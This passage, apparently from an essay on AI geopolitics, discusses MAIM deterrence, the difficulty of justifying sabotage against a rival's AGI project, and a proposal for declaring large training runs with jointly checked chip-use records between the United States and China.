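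*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even a working deterrent might not last, because better chips and algorithms would gradually make dangerous projects harder to police. It also finds that the risk of escalation rises under both deterrence and a race, so deterrence has to be judged by how much time it provides for making AI safe.

On the evidence so far, MAIM works better as a prediction that states will consider sabotage than as a rule for when to carry it out. To justify an attack, a state would need a far higher probability that its rival is racing for AGI than the available signs can give, and by the time it had that, the project might be nearly finished.

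Daley describes a more modest arrangement in which the United States and China could keep training AI systems but would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body check the records of chip use. An undeclared run would then be a far stronger sign of a race for AGI than any data center is now, because a company with nothing to hide would have declared it. But the records that reassure a rival can also reveal valuable secrets, and a country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn anyone.
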